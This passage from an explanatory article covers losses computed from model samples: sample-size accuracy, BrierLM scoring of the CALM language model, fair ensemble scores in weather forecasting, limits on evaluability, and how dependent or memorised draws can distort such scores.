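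The claim can be defended on a narrow reading. In the paper's general definition, the model and the target each have their own sampling scheme, with separate rules for when to stop. Inverse binomial sampling doesn't fit this definition, because it stops drawing from the model when a draw matches the observation from the target. But it uses only draws from the model and the target, and its expected value is the cross-entropy, so it still does what the claim describes.

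The advantage of the Poisson loss is that the evaluator can finish sampling the model before seeing any observation. A weather service has to work this way because it issues its forecasts before the weather happens. An evaluator who can keep running the model afterwards is better off with inverse binomial sampling, because its variance is bounded.

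## Accuracy, cost and use in practice

A proper loss has the right average, but a score from a limited number of draws can be far from it. Kimpara and colleagues tested this with simulated pairs of distributions over 10,000 outputs. They calculated the squared-distance loss of Claim 3 and the Poisson loss for cross-entropy, using up to a million draws in total, and ran 30 trials at each setting.

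Kimpara, Frongillo and Waggoner's main example uses two Zipf distributions, in which a few outputs are very common and most are rare, as with words in a language. The probability of the k-th most common output is proportional to 1/k under the model and 1/k² under the target. For both losses, the average over the trials came within about 10% of the true value once the number of draws passed K log K, where K is the number of possible outputs. For K = 10,000, that is about 92,000 draws, using natural logarithms.

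This threshold isn't a general rule, because the number of draws needed depends heavily on the pair of distributions. The squared distance between the two Zipf distributions is 0.27, and about 95% of it comes from one output, which has probability 0.61 under the target and 0.10 under the model. Based on the variance of the loss, about 400 draws from each side are enough to reduce the standard error (the typical size of the error) to a tenth of the squared distance.

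Another of their pairs is much harder because it compares a uniform distribution with an almost flat Zipf distribution, whose probabilities are proportional to 1/k^0.01. The squared distance is only about one hundred-millionth, and even with half a million draws from each side, the standard error is more than five times as large. Kimpara and colleagues acknowledge that the relative error is hard to keep low when the distance is close to zero.

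### What "four draws suffice" leaves out

Four draws are enough for the true distribution to score best on average, but rarely enough to tell whether a particular model is good.

Suppose a model is uniform over 10,000 outputs and the target is uniform over half of them. The squared distance between them is 1/10,000. If we take two draws from each, more than 99.9% of the time none of the four match, and the loss is exactly zero. The standard deviation of the loss is about 0.02, or 200 times the squared distance. To reduce the standard error to the size of the squared distance, we would have to average about 40,000 separate four-draw losses, which takes 160,000 draws.

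A single large batch needs only about 316 draws from each side, or 632 in total, because the loss compares pairs of draws and the number of pairs grows with the square of the batch size. The 40,000 small batches contain 40,000 pairs of model draws, while 316 model draws form almost 50,000.

Kimpara and colleagues found that one large batch was generally more accurate than the average of many small ones, and suggested that this might always be true. It is true for the squared distance. Averaging the small batches' mean score over every possible way of dividing up the draws gives the score of the single large batch, and this extra averaging can't increase the variance.

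In their experiments, though, batch size made little difference to the squared distance, because the most common output of each of the two Zipf distributions comes up so often that even small batches contain plenty of matches. Splitting all the draws into four-draw scores only doubles the variance for these distributions, but multiplies it by about 250 in the uniform example.

Whole sentences are much harder than either example, because two sampled sentences are almost never identical. Suppose a model and a target each spread their probability evenly over a trillion sentences. Ten thousand draws from the model form about 50 million pairs, and the chance that even one pair matches is about 1 in 20,000. The loss is therefore almost always exactly zero, whether the model is perfect or has no sentence in common with the target. The loss would still detect a model that keeps repeating a few sentences,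 since that model's own draws would match.

One option is to use a kernel score, which gives credit for similar outputs as well as identical ones. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, applies kernel scores to models that generate images, audio and text. Another option is to keep exact matching but compare much shorter pieces of text.

### Scoring language models with BrierLM

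Shao and colleagues score short pieces of text to evaluate CALM, their language model that generates vectors instead of tokens. At each position in a test text, the model receives the real text up to that point and produces two continuations. The score is the number of continuations that match the real one, minus 1 if the two match each other. This is the Brier loss with its sign reversed, so higher is better. They calculate the score separately for runs of one, two, three and four tokens and average each over the test text. Their measure, BrierLM, is the geometric mean of the four averages, multiplied by 100.

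The scores fall quickly as the runs of tokens get longer. One version of CALM scored 21.8 for single tokens, 6.9 for two, 2.6 for three and 1.25 for four. If each further token only halved the score, a run of 20 tokens would score about 0.00002, which would be too small to distinguish from noise on any ordinary test set.

The true distribution still scores highest under the geometric mean, because it has the highest expected score at all four lengths. But a 10% change in the four-token score affects the mean as much as a 10% change in the single-token score, even though the four-token score is based on far fewer matches. The geometric mean of four unbiased estimates is also slightly biased, though the bias shrinks as the test set grows.

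Shao and colleagues compared BrierLM with cross-entropy on ordinary language models, for which both can be computed. Across different models and stages of training, the correlation was −0.966, and the correlation between the rankings was −0.991. The correlations are negative because a good model has a high BrierLM and a low cross-entropy. Both measures improve as a model trains, so a strong correlation across training stages is weaker evidence that they would rank two good models of different kinds the same way.

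BrierLM made it possible to compare CALM with ordinary models. A CALM with 371 million parameters scored 5.72, slightly below the 6.05 of an ordinary model with 281 million, but took 44% less computation to train.

Kimpara and colleagues showed in 2023 that two draws from the model and one from the target are enough to estimate the Brier score. Shao and colleagues later presented this method as new, without citing the 2023 paper, but they went beyond it by applying the estimate to runs of tokens and testing it on real language models.

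### Training on a loss computed from draws

Kimpara and colleagues left training for later work. The Brier loss is awkward for training because it depends on exact matches. Developers train neural networks by making small changes that lower the loss, but a small change to an output vector usually doesn't affect whether it equals another. Shao and colleagues train CALM on the energy score instead, because it uses distances between vectors, which change gradually.

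The energy score is the energy distance without the term that depends only on the target. It is estimated from eight model vectors at each step, again without pairing any vector with itself. The score subtracts the average distance between model vectors, which keeps the model from producing the same vector every time.

The 100 target vectors at each position all come from the one real continuation of the text. The encoder turns that continuation into a narrow bell-shaped distribution, and the 100 vectors are samples from it. Using 100 samples reduces the noise from the encoding but not the noise from having seen only one continuation. The loss is still proper because, like the Brier loss, it needs only one target draw.

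The loss is proper with two or more model vectors, but using more vectors gave better models. Going from two to eight raised BrierLM from 4.37 to 4.70 and increased training compute by about a fifth. Going to twelve raised BrierLM to 4.72 and increased compute by another 13%.

Shao and colleagues also tried squaring the distances, and BrierLM fell to zero. Squaring makes the loss proper but not strictly proper, since any distribution with the right average vector has the lowest expected loss.

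### Fair scores in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters, who have many model draws but only one observation, were working on proper losses of this kind a decade earlier. *Three recommendations for evaluating climate predictions* (Fricker, Ferro and Stephenson, 2013) introduced "fair" scores for ensembles. A score is fair if an ensemble does best on average when its members come from the same distribution as the observation, which is black-box properness with one target draw.

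*Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (Ferro, 2014) described a general class of fair scores for yes-or-no events and showed that the usual Brier score for ensembles isn't fair. The corrected Brier score subtracts the same variance estimate as Claim 2. Kimpara and colleagues prove more general theorems and use weather forecasting as an example, but they don't cite this work.

For quantities such as temperature, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It is the average distance between an ensemble member and the observation, minus half the average distance between two members. The uncorrected version understates the ensemble's spread because it includes each member's zero distance from itself. The fair score leaves out those zeros. Suppose the weather and an ensemble of eight members follow bell curves with the same centre, and the weather has a standard deviation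 of 1. The uncorrected score is best on average when the ensemble's standard deviation is 0.79, while the fair score is best at 1.

An uncorrected score can also favor larger ensembles. Siegert and colleagues found this when they used the log score to evaluate forecasts of European summer temperatures. The uncorrected score ranked large ensembles of past temperatures above smaller ensembles from a physical climate model, and their corrected score reversed the order.

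A fair score isn't always the right choice. The forecast-scoring package scoringrules uses uncorrected scores by default, according to its documentation, *Ensemble forecasts*. Its developers reason that people making decisions usually have only the ensemble members to go on, so the quality of those members matters more to them than the distribution they were drawn from.

Developers now train weather models directly on such scores. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, name AIFS-CRPS, FGN, FourCastNet 3 and Huracan among the global models trained this way. They also describe a weakness of the fair CRPS in training. If every ensemble member but one equals the observation, the score is zero wherever the last member lies, so training does not correct that member even when it is far from the observation.

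Their remedy is to mix 95% of the fair score with 5% of the uncorrected one. The mixture is not exactly proper, but it is close. In the bell-curve example with eight members, the standard deviation with the best expected score becomes 0.99.

Lang and colleagues then trained versions of AIFS-CRPS on different scores. One used the CRPS at each point on the map separately, which can't detect whether the points fit together into realistic weather. Another used an energy score for the whole map, which is strictly proper and so can in principle detect any error. With the energy score, forecast skill was similar outside the tropics and slightly worse within them, and both scores controlled small-scale variation poorly. Scoring large and small weather patterns separately helped much more. Even a strictly proper score may penalize some serious errors so lightly that training barely corrects them.

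### Which comparisons samples can settle

In *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) ask when a finite sample from the target is enough to tell which of two models is closer to it. They assume the evaluator knows the probabilities of both models, so anything impossible in their setting is also impossible for someone who can only sample the models.

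They prove that no sample size is enough for the KL divergence. Suppose two models agree except on two very rare outputs, A and B. One model gives A a small probability and B a probability of almost zero, and the other does the reverse. If the target equals one of the models, the divergence of the other grows without limit as the near-zero probability approaches zero. But a sample that contains neither A nor B doesn't show which model matches the target.

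This doesn't conflict with the unbiased estimates of cross-entropy. Inverse binomial sampling limits the noise from the model's draws, but the evaluator may still miss a rare observation on which the model has a very high loss. The proof also relies on extremely small probabilities. If the log loss of both models has a known upper limit, averaging over enough observations does show which is better.

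The results are better for distances based on tests, such as whether a program runs. The distance is the largest gap, over some set of tests, between the pass rates of the model and the target. If the set of tests is simple enough, samples can rank any two models as precisely as we like. If it is too rich, an evaluator can still choose a model whose distance is at most three times that of the other, plus a small error, and no method can guarantee a factor below three. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to tests with numerical scores. It also shows that when the number of possible outputs is finite, a sample proportional to that number is enough for a precise estimate.

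Even with the Brier loss, the sampling error can be far larger than the distance that matters. Each score uses two model draws and one target draw and lies between −1 and 1, so the average of about 74,000 independent scores is within 0.01 of the expected loss at least 95% of the time, however many outputs there are. But if the model and the target are each uniform over 500,000 outputs and have none in common, their squared distance is only 0.000004.

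### Independent draws and honest providers

All these losses assume that the draws are independent, but a provider that wants a good score might return draws that aren't. Suppose the target is a fair coin with sides A and B, and the evaluator asks for two model draws. A provider that always returns one A and one B gets a Brier loss of −1 every time, because the two draws never match each other and exactly one of them matches the target draw. An honest provider with a perfect model averages −0.5.

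Larger batches reduce the gain from this trick. With 100 draws, a provider that returns exactly fifty As and fifty Bs has an expected loss only about 0.005 below an honest provider's. The evaluator can also request the outputs through separate accounts, mixed with other requests, so that the provider can't easily tell which ones belong together. The average squared-distance loss can't be negative when the draws are independent. With two draws each from the provider and the target, a provider that returns one A and one B averages −0.5, which reveals the trick.

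Draws can be dependent even when no one is being dishonest. A service may store an answer and return it again, which adds collisions and makes the model look less varied than it is. A weather centre may choose an ensemble's starting conditions jointly so that the members spread out. Ferro showed that fair scores exist for some kinds of dependence between members but not for others.

The target draws also have to be new to the model. If a provider knows the observation in advance, it can return two copies of it and get a loss of −1, the lowest possible. A model that has memorised the test text during training can do the same without anyone intending it. Talwar (2026) proved in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* that when test examples may have been in the training data, a model's answers on them are enough for an accurate evaluation only if a fairly small number of cases make up nearly all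 of the distribution. Single words meet this condition. In a collection of Reddit posts with 3.46 million distinct words, the 10,000 most common account for nearly 93% of the text. Long passages are much less likely to meet it, so the evaluator needs fresh text for them.

Even with independent draws and fresh text, a perfect score shows only that the model matches the target, including its mistakes. Suppose 90% of the target's answers to a question are right and 10% repeat a common error. A model that makes the error 10% of the time has an expected Brier loss of −0.82, while a model that always gives the right answer has a worse loss of −0.80.
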